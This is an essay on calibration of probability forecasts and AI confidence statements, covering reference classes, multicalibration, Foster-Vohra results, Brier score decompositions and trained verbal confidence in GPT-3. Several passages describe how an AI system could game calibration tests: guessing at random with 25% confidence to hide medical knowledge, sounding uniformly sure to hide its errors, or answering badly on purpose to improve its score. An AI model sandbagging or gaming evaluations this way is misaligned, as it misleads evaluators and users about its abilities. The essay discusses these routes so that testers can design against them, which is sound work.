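The generality problem is less serious for a tester than for a philosopher, because a tester can check several types at once, whereas a theory of whether Smith's belief is justified needs one correct type. The tester still has to decide which types matter enough to check.

### Dividing events by what is at stake

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because users can choose a method of prediction that is likely to be calibrated on the sets of events they care about. To identify those sets, he starts with what calibration tells a user. He calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if

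$$\sum_i p_i=\sum_i y_i,$$

so that the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. This is the weaker condition that compares averages, applied to any set. It tells the user how many events will happen, but not which ones. That is enough only if the user cares equally about all of them.

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 answers about everyday matters, where a mistake does the user 1 unit of harm, and 100 answers about drug doses, where a mistake does 100 units. It states 90% confidence in every answer, and 90% of the 1,000 answers are right.

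| Kind of answer | Answers | Mistakes expected | Actual mistakes | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Drug doses | 100 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,090 | 4,060 |

The chatbot is perfectly calibrated overall, but the user pays almost four times the expected cost because too many of its mistakes are expensive. If the chatbot had been calibrated on each kind of answer separately, the expected cost would have been correct.

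Höltgen proves this in general. Let $u_i(1)$ be the utility, or value to the user, if event $i$ happens, and $u_i(0)$ the utility if it doesn't. Suppose the predictions are calibrated on every set of events with the same $u_i(1)$ and on every set with the same $u_i(0)$. Then

$$\sum_i\bigl[y_i u_i(1)+(1-y_i)u_i(0)\bigr]=\sum_i\bigl[p_i u_i(1)+(1-p_i)u_i(0)\bigr].$$

The left side is the total utility the user receives, and the right side is the total the user would expect from the predictions. To prove that they are equal, we group the terms with the same utility. We then multiply each utility by the number of times it occurs, and calibration on these sets means that the probabilities give exactly that number.

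Users can therefore compare two policies by their expected utility. If the predictions meet the condition under both policies, the policy with the higher expected total will also have the higher actual total. Höltgen calls the mathematics almost trivial, but the result explains why acting on probabilities works over a finite set of decisions, even if the probabilities aren't "true" in any deeper sense.

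### Why equal forecasts are often the right groups

Höltgen uses the result to explain when plain calibration is enough. In his version of the umbrella decision, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1, getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 3, and the other two outcomes have no loss, so it makes sense to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. The relevant sets are the days with forecasts above 25% and the days with forecasts below it. Someone who minds the rain less would divide the days at a higher threshold. A forecaster who is calibrated at each stated probability is calibrated on all these sets, so all of these users can rely on the same forecasts.

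A forecaster who always states the base rate also meets this condition. Suppose that over 100 days one forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days, of which 6 are wet, and a 50% chance on the other 40, of which 20 are wet. Another forecaster says 26%, the base rate, every day.

| Forecasts | User's policy | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | Umbrella on the "50%" days | 38 | 38 |
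| 26% every day | Umbrella every day | 74 | 74 |

Both forecasters let users predict their total cost correctly, but users who rely on the base rate have almost twice the cost. Höltgen therefore says calibration shouldn't be the only standard for judging predictions.

Plain calibration is enough here because the trade-off is the same every day. If umbrellas are less useful in strong wind, the forecasts also need to be calibrated on windy days and calm days separately. As users consider more policies, the forecasts must be calibrated on more event types. To compare every possible combination of decisions over the 100 days in this way, users would need forecasts that are always 0% or 100% and always right.

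The result is also less useful for people who make only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Höltgen thinks calibration on such a small set is too much to hope for. He says that good past calibration still gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but that it may be sensible to be more cautious than expected utility alone would suggest.

### Candidate types for AI answers

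A company that publishes a general benchmark doesn't know what each user has at stake, so it needs event types it can identify from the questions. The table compares five candidates by who can define them and how the system could affect which answers belong to them.

| Event type | Who can define it | How the system could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Anyone who reads the question | By declining questions or choosing its own |
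| Difficulty | A tester who knows how often people or other systems succeed | Directly, if the tester uses its own confidence or success rate |
| Language | Anyone who reads the question | By choosing the language of its answer, if the tester uses that |
| Source of the question | Whoever assembled the test | Not during the test, but its developer may have trained it on that source |
| Stakes | The user, or an organisation that knows how people use the answers | By changing what the user does |

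The last column matters because a system that can move answers between types can hide its errors. Suppose a tester counts a question as difficult whenever the system's answer expresses doubt. A system that sounds sure of everything would then have no questions counted as difficult, and its mistakes on hard questions would be mixed in with its results on easy ones. Dawid's requirement that testers choose cases without using the outcome doesn't prevent this, because the choice may still depend on the forecast. Testers can prevent it by labelling the questions before the system answers and counting any refusals.

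Groups that depend on a model's own output, such as those that Fedorova and colleagues based on its written reasoning, can help a developer correct the model's confidence. But they are less suitable for an outside test, because a developer could train the model to write its reasoning differently.

Of the five types, difficulty is probably the most useful for detecting a system that states the same confidence for everything, because success rates differ most between easy and hard questions. It is also the hardest to define independently of the system being tested. Questions that people find hard may be easy for a language model, so the success rates of several other models might be a better measure. Topic and language are easier to label, but a system that is equally accurate in every language can state one constant confidence and pass a test that divides questions only by language.

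Grouping questions by source helps show whether calibration carries over between settings. A system may be well calibrated on exam questions but much too confident on questions from real users. The developer has more influence here than the system does, because the developer chooses the training data. If that data included a public set of questions, the system's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere.

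Stakes are most clearly connected to what users need, but they depend partly on the forecast. If a chatbot is 99% confident about a drug dose, the user may take the drug without checking, and a mistake could be very harmful. If it is only 60% confident, the user may ask a pharmacist, and the same mistake causes only a few minutes' delay. A hospital that uses the chatbot could avoid this problem by grouping questions in advance by the harm a wrong answer could do if someone acted on it. The groups would only roughly match each user's actual stakes, but Höltgen shows that calibration on groups of approximately equal utility is enough to predict total utility approximately.

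## Can an uninformative forecaster pass a type-relative test as well?

An uninformative forecaster can pass a type-relative test too. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of each event type can state that number for every event of the type and pass perfectly. On some tests the forecaster doesn't even need to know the base rates, because the way the designer wrote the questions gives every type the same one. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can start with no knowledge and still become calibrated, whatever the outcomes are. Finer event types make it more difficult for such forecasters to pass, but calibration on finer types is also harder to test.

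### Stating the average of each type

Forecaster A gave 60% to all 1,000 statements and failed once the easy statements were separated from the hard ones. To pass, it needs to learn only two numbers, 90% for easy statements and 30% for hard ones. It would then be a type-average forecaster, which treats all events of the same type alike.

The table compares it with forecaster B, who gave 95% to some statements and 5% to others. The last row replaces each of B's numbers with how often statements of that type were true when B gave that number. On easy statements, for example, "95%" becomes 93% and "5%" becomes 60%.

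| Forecaster | ECE within types | Brier score | AUROC, all statements | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type averages | 0.00 | 0.150 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.111 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| B, corrected within types | 0.00 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The type-average forecaster and the corrected version of B both pass perfectly, so the test can't show which is more useful. The AUROC over all statements is also misleading. The type-average forecaster gets 0.81 because easy statements are more often true, but within each type it does no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. A user who asks only hard questions would get "30%" from it every time.

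The same weakness appears in fairness rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that earlier approaches required calibration only on protected groups, such as those defined by race. A lender could satisfy such a rule by assigning everyone in a group that group's average chance of repaying. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls this "algorithmic stereotyping".

### Do overlapping types prevent this?

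Höltgen doubts that multicalibration improves much on type averages. He says algorithms that achieve calibration by adjusting to past outcomes often converge to base rates. They can be adapted to smaller patches of cases, but in his view this is "not much better than simply predicting the average per patch". With such patches, someone has decided in advance which cases will get different forecasts. He contrasts this with human weather forecasters, who were trained to sort weather situations by how likely rain seemed and then give a calibrated forecast for each category.

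If the types don't overlap, Höltgen is right about what the test guarantees, since the type averages always pass. If they do overlap, a case can belong to several types with different averages. In the earlier example, the system is right on 30% of medical questions in French, 50% of other medical questions, 70% of other French questions and 90% of the rest. A medical question in French belongs to a topic with an average of 40% and a language with an average of 50%, and stating either number fails the test. A forecaster that uses only topic and language can be calibrated on both divisions only by stating the exact rate for each of the four combinations. It therefore has to give French and non-French medical questions different probabilities, even though "medical questions in French" was not one of the listed types.

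The weaker condition compares only averages, so a forecaster could satisfy it by stating 40% for medical questions in both languages, 60% for the other French questions and 100% for the rest. The average would be right for each topic and each language, but the forecaster would be certain about answers that are wrong 10% of the time.

Overlap between types also doesn't always force a forecaster to make distinctions. Suppose instead that the system is right on 90% of medical questions in French and 90% of non-medical questions in other languages, but on only 10% of the other two kinds. Its accuracy is then 50% for each topic and each language, so a forecaster that always gives 50% passes the test on both divisions. To catch this forecaster, the tester would have to add combinations, such as medical questions in French, to the list of types.

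The result also depends on the starting forecaster, because a procedure that corrects an existing forecaster can keep the distinctions it already makes. Correcting A within types gives a Brier score of 0.150, while correcting B gives 0.091. Höltgen's remark is therefore fair for algorithms that learn only from past outcomes, and for the minimum that a short list of types requires. It is too harsh for corrections to a well-informed forecaster and for long lists of overlapping groups. As *Low-Degree Multicalibration* explains, a rich enough list forces the forecaster to capture differences within each subpopulation.

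### Negations and shuffled options

A forecaster needs some knowledge to work out how often statements of each type are true, unless the test's design reveals it. When every statement appears with its negation, exactly half the statements are true, both overall and within every topic, so a constant forecast of 50% passes. The same holds for any other type that always contains both members of a pair, including types based on difficulty, language or source. Adding more of these types, even overlapping ones, does not make the constant forecast fail.

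Scoring the statements separately from their negations can expose a forecaster who always says 50%. If 10 of 100 bills pass, for example, this forecaster is off by 40 points on each half of the test. This works because one statement in each pair describes a change and the other describes things staying as they are. It wouldn't work for pairs such as "Ann beats Beth" and "Beth beats Ann" if the designer chose the order at random, since the order would then carry no information about who wins. The tester could instead separate statements in which the favourite wins from statements in which the favourite loses.

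Likewise, a forecaster who gives 25% to every option of a four-option question passes within every topic. Shuffling the options makes each letter correct about a quarter of the time, so dividing by letter doesn't expose this forecaster either. Types based on the content of the options might expose it. For example, if the longest option were correct 40% of the time, the forecaster's 25% would be 15 points too low for those options.

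A system that chooses its own answer can pass even more reliably. It can pick one of the four letters at random and state 25% confidence. Its chance of being right is then 25% on every question, so it is calibrated on every type based on the questions, apart from chance variation. A system that knows medicine well could hide its knowledge this way, and only its low accuracy would show that it was guessing.

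### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

These forecasters pass because they know the base rates or can work them out. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the process behind it. The forecaster has to choose its forecasts partly at random, because without randomness it will always do badly on some sequence, such as one where it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

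As Belot notes, randomness helps only if the adversary who controls the weather must choose each day's weather before seeing the forecast.

A small example shows why hiding the number helps. Suppose that so far it has snowed too often on the "45%" days and too rarely on the "55%" days. If the adversary can see the forecast, it makes it snow after "45%" and keeps it dry after "55%". Either way, the total error grows by 0.55 that day. Now suppose the forecaster secretly tosses a coin to choose between the two numbers. If it snows, a forecast of 45% adds 0.55 to the excess of snow on those days, but a forecast of 55% removes 0.45 from the shortfall on the others. The average change is

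$$\tfrac12(0.55)-\tfrac12(0.45)=0.05.$$

If it stays dry, the average change is also 0.05. The adversary can't do any better, and the forecaster can shrink the 0.05 by using two numbers that are closer together. The forecaster needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes, but no knowledge of the weather.

### The idea of the proof

In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) writes up a short proof that he first gave in 1995. The proof uses a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Both know everything that happened on earlier days, but they choose at the same time. The game lasts $T$ days, and the forecaster may use only $N$ evenly spaced probabilities.

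Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any use of chance. Each day, the forecaster can work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Rounding causes an error of at most $1/(2N)$, and Hart shows that chance variation adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average. The expected ECE is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2N}+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}.$$

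With ten permitted values and 1,000 days, this is 5 points from rounding and 5 from chance, or 10 in total.

The next step uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies in which the players can randomise. If the forecaster can keep the expected error to 10 points whenever it knows in advance which strategy it faces, then it has a single randomised strategy that keeps the expected error to 10 points without that knowledge.

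Hart says this can look like a logical mistake, like concluding that one person is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. According to him, journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first version. His own proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't describe it. Other researchers have constructed such strategies.

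The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Hart's proof guarantees an error of $1/N$ only after $N^3$ days, which means a million days for an error of one percentage point. Equivalently, the total error over $T$ days grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) reduces the exponent to about 0.6629. This is the first specific exponent below two thirds, although earlier researchers had proved that some improvement was possible.

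### Passing many tests at once

Checking several types of day may not be enough to catch this forecaster, and Foster and Vohra (2011) show why in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days followed by two wet days. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. It fails on days that follow two dry days, because those days are always wet.

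Using a much longer list doesn't solve the problem. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) show that for any countable list of rules, there is a forecasting method that passes every rule on the list, for every infinite sequence of outcomes. A countable list is one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. It can include every rule that a computer program could apply to past outcomes, combined with ranges of the forecast.

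This forecaster begins with no knowledge, but its forecasts can become informative. To pass the check on days that follow two dry days, it has to learn to give rain a high probability on those days. A long list of rules therefore requires it to learn many patterns, though with a short list it may learn little more than the average for each type.

Event types do make the task slightly harder for a forecaster who learns in this way. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that with only three non-overlapping groups, the total error over $T$ days can be forced to grow about as fast as $T^{2/3}$, if group membership may depend on the forecast. Plain calibration allows slower growth. But even at the faster rate, the average error per day shrinks towards zero, so the forecaster still passes eventually but needs more days.

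Uninformative forecasters can pass other tests besides calibration. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and is very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use a randomised strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if it is one of several good tests, because the forecaster can prepare for a random choice among them.

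This theorem doesn't apply to every test. The survey describes one that compares several forecasters and checks whether each is calibrated given what the others predicted, which an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Another test assumes that forecasters have limited computing power, because passing it without knowledge would require factoring large numbers.

### Why this strategy fails on a fixed benchmark

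A typical AI benchmark is easier than Foster and Vohra's game because its answer key is fixed, so there is no adversary. But the system usually gets no feedback until it has answered everything, so it can't adjust if its "70%" answers have been right too often or too rarely.

Benchmarks are also short. Even if a 200-question test revealed each answer immediately, the smallest error Hart's formula could guarantee would be about 16 points. Dividing the questions by topic would leave fewer outcomes to learn from in each type. The results for infinitely many rules guarantee success only in the long run, not over 200 questions.

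The theorems therefore don't explain a good calibration score on a fixed test without feedback. A system could still get one by learning the relevant base rates during training. Its developer could also run several versions on the same public test, look up the accuracy on each topic, and adjust the next version's confidence to match. That would produce type averages without any randomness. Contests about real events are closer to Foster and Vohra's game because outcomes arrive over time, but many forecasts are due before earlier questions have been settled.

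### Training GPT-3 on type averages

Researchers have also deliberately used type averages as training labels. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic questions. Their test suite has 21 kinds of task, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers are written.

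For each training sub-task, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions, calculated the share that GPT-3 answered correctly, and used that share as the label for every answer in the sub-task. If GPT-3 got 30% of a sub-task right, they trained it to say "30%" after each answer, including the correct ones. They acknowledged that this could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low label because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications.

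They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and tested it on two other sets. One had questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and the other had multiplication and division questions. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the questions with several answers, so good calibration required much higher confidence on those. The calibration error in the table is similar to ECE, but uses bins with equal numbers of answers. The constant is the single probability that gave the best Brier score on the training questions.

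| Source of the confidence | Brier, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier, multiply or divide | Calibration error, multiply or divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's own words, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
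| The same constant every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On questions with several answers, the stated numbers were clearly the best, though still too low on average. On multiplication and division, their Brier score was no better than the constant's, and their calibration error was more than twice as large. The constant did well on these questions because GPT-3 was about as accurate on them as on the training questions.

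### Did GPT-3 learn more than the averages?

The test questions came from new kinds of task, so GPT-3 couldn't just repeat averages it had memorised. But it could have learned a rule for estimating them, such as lower confidence for larger numbers. To check this, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence with one of five words instead of a number. On multiplication and division, GPT-3's Brier score was 0.127 and the simple model's was 0.177. On questions with several answers, the scores were much closer, at 0.290 and 0.297.

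Other evidence suggests that GPT-3 already had useful information before this training. When Lin and colleagues put 50 labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model, its calibration was almost as good. They also trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the questions and answers, and it partly predicted which answers were right on the new tasks. They call this evidence tentative.

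A forecaster who knows which of two answers is right should say 100% and 0%, but if both answers belong to a sub-task with 50% accuracy, the training labels push both forecasts towards 50%. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 eventually kept getting closer to the labels while its Brier score on individual training questions stopped improving or got worse, so they stopped training after about 2,700 examples. If the score got worse because GPT-3 was losing distinctions between questions in the same sub-task, it must have known more than the sub-task averages, but a score that only levelled off wouldn't show this.

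None of these comparisons is within a single sub-task. A more direct test would be whether GPT-3 was more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones on questions with the same operation, number of digits and format. Without that test, the results suggest that GPT-3 learned more than a few obvious signs of difficulty, but not that it could tell which individual answers were wrong.

Later researchers have used labels for individual answers. Damani and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.69 this way, but that figure covers the whole test, so some of it could still come from recognising easier kinds of question. Fedorova and colleagues looked within topics and found differences between answers with similar confidence, which shows that topic averages had left out information available for each answer.

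### When every case has its own type

Type averages hide differences within a type, so an obvious response is to make the types smaller. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common cases, where the first is always true and the other two are always false. A forecaster gives them probabilities of 20%, 90% and 20%. If the first and third cases form one type, half of the events in that type happen, which is close enough to 20% to pass at the example's loose tolerance. Only the second forecast changes, from 90% to 0%. If the first case gets its own type, its forecast also changes, from 20% to 100%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.013.

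If every distinguishable case has its own type, exact calibration requires

$$p(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x\,] \quad\text{for every case } x.$$

No forecast based on what $x$ records about the case has a lower expected Brier score than this one. At this limit, a type-average forecaster is no longer uninformative, because each type's average is the probability for that exact case.

However, a test usually provides only one outcome per case, which can't distinguish a true probability of 70% from one of 60%. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, illustrate the problem with a forecaster who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The coin may be fair, or the forecaster may be unable to tell apart two kinds of coin with opposite biases. The forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in either case. Johnson and colleagues note that one outcome per case is generally not enough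 to tell how close a forecaster is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about them.

Two independent outcomes per case can reveal the difference. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Two tosses of the same coin then match on 82% of occasions, compared with 50% for fair coins. The chance of two heads also shows how much the true probabilities vary:

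$$\Pr(\text{two heads})-\Pr(\text{heads})^2=0.41-0.25=0.16.$$

This is the average squared distance between the forecast of 50% and the true probabilities of 90% and 10%. It is 0 for fair coins. Johnson and colleagues use the idea to train models on pairs of answers to the same question. If giving a well-calibrated model one answer improves its prediction of the other, its original prediction did not fully match the true probabilities.

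Similarly, if an AI system's answers vary, testers can ask it the same question many times in separate conversations and compare its confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Each question then becomes an event type with many outcomes. If the system always gives the same answer, repeating the question adds nothing, because the answer is either right every time or wrong every time.

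## Do proper scoring rules make event types unnecessary?

Even without a list of event types, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score exposes a forecaster who always states the base rate. But the score is an average over all the questions and depends on how hard they are, so a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still do worse than a constant forecast on half of its questions. A system that rates its own answers can also improve its Brier score by answering badly on purpose, unless it gets separate credit for being right.

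### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives probability $v$ to a share $w_v$ of the events, and a share $f_v$ of those events happen. If the overall base rate is $b$, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_v w_v(v-f_v)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_v w_v(f_v-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

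Base-rate uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the base rate every time. Resolution improves the score, and it is larger when events that received different probabilities also happened at different rates. The calibration error uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them.

Forecaster A gave 60% to all 1,000 statements, of which 600 were true. Forecaster B gave 95% to 600 of the statements, of which 540 were true, and 5% to the other 400, of which 60 were true.

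| Forecaster | Base-rate uncertainty | Resolution | Squared calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2400 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2400 |
| B | 0.2400 | 0.1350 | 0.0055 | 0.1105 |

A has the better ECE, at 0 against B's 0.07, but B has the better Brier score. Miscalibration worsens B's Brier score by 0.0055, while separating true statements from false ones improves it by 0.135. A would overtake B only if B's probabilities were about 37 points away from the observed frequencies on a typical statement.

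Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that anyone testing forecasters for expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error as small as it likes. They also show how to remove a forecaster's calibration error without losing its expertise. Each time B says "95%", their method replaces it with the share of B's earlier "95%" statements that turned out to be true. In the long run, this gives a Brier score no worse than B's score without the calibration error (0.105 here).

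The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the related point that a statistical correction can always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. That holds for corrections that use only the forecast. A correction that also uses each statement's type adds information, which is why correcting B separately on easy and hard statements lowered its Brier score to 0.091.

### Refinement

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call a forecaster like A well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who knows the base rate. They compare calibrated forecasters by refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who heard only the first one's forecasts could produce forecasts like the other's, using a random device if necessary, and still be calibrated. After correction, B says 90% or 15%. Anyone can turn those forecasts into A's by replacing each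 with 60%, but nobody can recover B's forecasts from A's. The least refined forecaster always gives the base rate, and the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the result to events with more than two possible outcomes. If one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, every strictly proper scoring rule gives it the better score.

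Often, though, neither is more refined. Take 100 statements, half of them true, and two calibrated forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Mistakes if the user must call each statement true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% for 50 statements, 20% for 50 | 0.16 | 20 |
| D | 100% for 20 statements, 0% for 20, 50% for 60 | 0.15 | 30 |

D has the better Brier score and suits a user who acts only when certain, but a user who has to decide about every statement does better with C. A tester who relies on proper scores therefore doesn't have to choose event types, but still has to choose a score.

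Every decision under uncertainty generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss to someone who acts on the forecast. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper scoring rule. But the choice of rule can still affect how forecasts compare on refinement. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts in which one matches or beats the other on the Brier score but loses on the spherical score, another proper rule.

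### Skill scores and AUROC

A Brier score of 0.11 is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative forecaster would have scored. A skill score, as *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it, expresses the gain over a reference forecaster as a share of the total possible gain. With the base-rate forecaster as the reference, this is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{b(1-b)}=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{calibration error}}{b(1-b)}.$$

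A's skill is 0 and B's is 0.54. A forecaster whose calibration error exceeds its resolution has negative skill, so its users would do better with the base rate.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If B halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay at 0.875, but its Brier score would double to 0.22. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that any correction that never reverses the order of two forecasts leaves the AUROC unchanged, apart from ties.

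The difference is large in practice. The table adds Brier scores to Damani and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the evidence removed. The skill column is calculated from their rounded figures, using the model's accuracy as the base rate.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement, after training for correct answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.59 |
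| Average probability of the words in those same answers | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.54 |
| A simple classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.55 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| A second language model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| The model's own statement, after training for correctness and calibration | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The word probabilities have the best AUROC but one of the worst Brier scores, because they are far too high. Even the best Brier score is only about a tenth of the way from a constant forecast's score to a perfect score. The last row's ECE of 0.03 did not show this.

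### How type-relative error fits into the Brier score

Plain calibration error can't detect that events with the same forecast happen at different rates in different types. Let $w_{vT}$ be the share of all events that have type $T$ and forecast $v$, and let $f_{vT}$ be how often those events happen. If every event belongs to one type, then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{v,T}w_{vT}(v-f_{vT})^2}_{\text{type-relative error}}=\underbrace{\sum_v w_v(v-f_v)^2}_{\text{plain error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{v,T}w_{vT}(f_{vT}-f_v)^2}_{\text{spread between types}}$$

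This follows from writing the gap $v-f_{vT}$ as $(v-f_v)+(f_v-f_{vT})$ and squaring it. The squares of the two parts give the two terms on the right. The product of the parts adds up to zero for each forecast $v$, because $f_v$ is the average of the $f_{vT}$.

| Forecaster | Plain squared error | Spread between easy and hard | Type-relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0000 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
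| B | 0.0055 | 0.0136 | 0.0191 |

B's ECE was 0.07 before and after the split, but its squared error more than tripled. Squaring gives extra weight to the worst group, the 50 easy statements that B rated at 5%, 30 of which were true.

Foster and Hart prove that the Brier score also splits when the groups are finer than the forecasts, as when cases given the same forecast are separated by type. The type-relative error is then exactly the amount by which the Brier score would fall if the forecaster replaced each probability with the frequency for that type. A's score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15, and B's from 0.1105 to 0.091. The strongest argument for relying on proper scores is therefore that the Brier score already includes the error that any tester's list of types would reveal.

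The difficulty is telling that error apart from everything else in the score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, split the expected Brier score into three losses:

- Calibration loss is the plain squared calibration error.
- Grouping loss is the spread of the true probabilities among cases that received the same forecast.
- Irreducible loss is what remains even for someone who states every true probability.

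In one of their examples, a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, but all the patients in one subgroup have it and 20% of those in the other do. If the subgroups are the same size, the spread between them is 0.16. Patients within a subgroup may differ too, so the grouping loss is at least 0.16. The spread between types is the part of the grouping loss that the list of types explains, and a better list explains more of it.

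Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a model with a Brier score of 0.15 could be as good as possible or could be poor, depending on the irreducible loss. The type-average forecaster, which gives 90% to easy statements and 30% to hard ones, scores 0.15. If nothing else about the statements helps to predict whether they are true, 0.15 is the best achievable score, but if a well-read person could tell exactly which ones are true, all of the 0.15 is grouping loss.

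The three losses also have to be reduced in different ways. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain that recalibrating the forecasts can reduce only the calibration loss. Reducing the grouping loss requires a forecaster that keeps more of the available information, and reducing the irreducible loss requires better information about the cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower limit on the grouping loss of existing image and language models and found that the loss was present, notably on data unlike the training data. They had to correct for the width of their bins, because if one bin holds every forecast from 50% to 100%, its cases will have different true probabilities even if every forecast is right.

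### One average for many kinds of question

Pooling different kinds of event can make an uninformative forecaster look skilled. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine forecasting whether the daily maximum temperature will be above zero on two islands, where nobody can do better than state each island's long-run frequency. Suppose it is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who states those two numbers has no skill on either island. When the days are pooled, however, the base rate is 50%, and the same forecasts get a skill score of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.84. The further apart the two climates are, the higher the pooled scores.

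Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the skill scores. The table does this for the 1,000 statements.

| Forecaster | Skill, all statements | Skill, easy | Skill, hard | Average of easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| Type averages | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.54 | −0.23 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
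| B, corrected within types | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

On the easy statements, which are half of the test, B does worse than a constant forecast. Its Brier score on them is 0.1105, while someone who said 90% to every one would get 0.09. Comparing B's scores on the easy and hard statements doesn't reveal this, because both are 0.1105, and neither does its overall skill of 0.54. B's forecasts on the easy statements do contain some information, since a correction makes their skill positive, as the last row shows.

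The mix of questions can even change which forecaster scores better. If 900 of the 1,000 statements were easy and B made mistakes at the same rates within each type, B's Brier score would still be 0.1105. The type-average forecaster's score would fall from 0.15 to 0.102, putting it ahead of B even though it had no new information.

Published averages can raise the same doubt. Damani and colleagues tested their calibrated model on six other sets of questions, from obscure facts to mathematics. Its average accuracy was 56.2% and its average Brier score was 0.21, which is lower (better) than the 0.246 it would have scored by giving 56.2% confidence on every answer. A forecaster that gave each set's accuracy as its confidence on every answer in that set would also beat 0.246 if the accuracies differ, and we can't tell from the averages alone whether it would beat 0.21.

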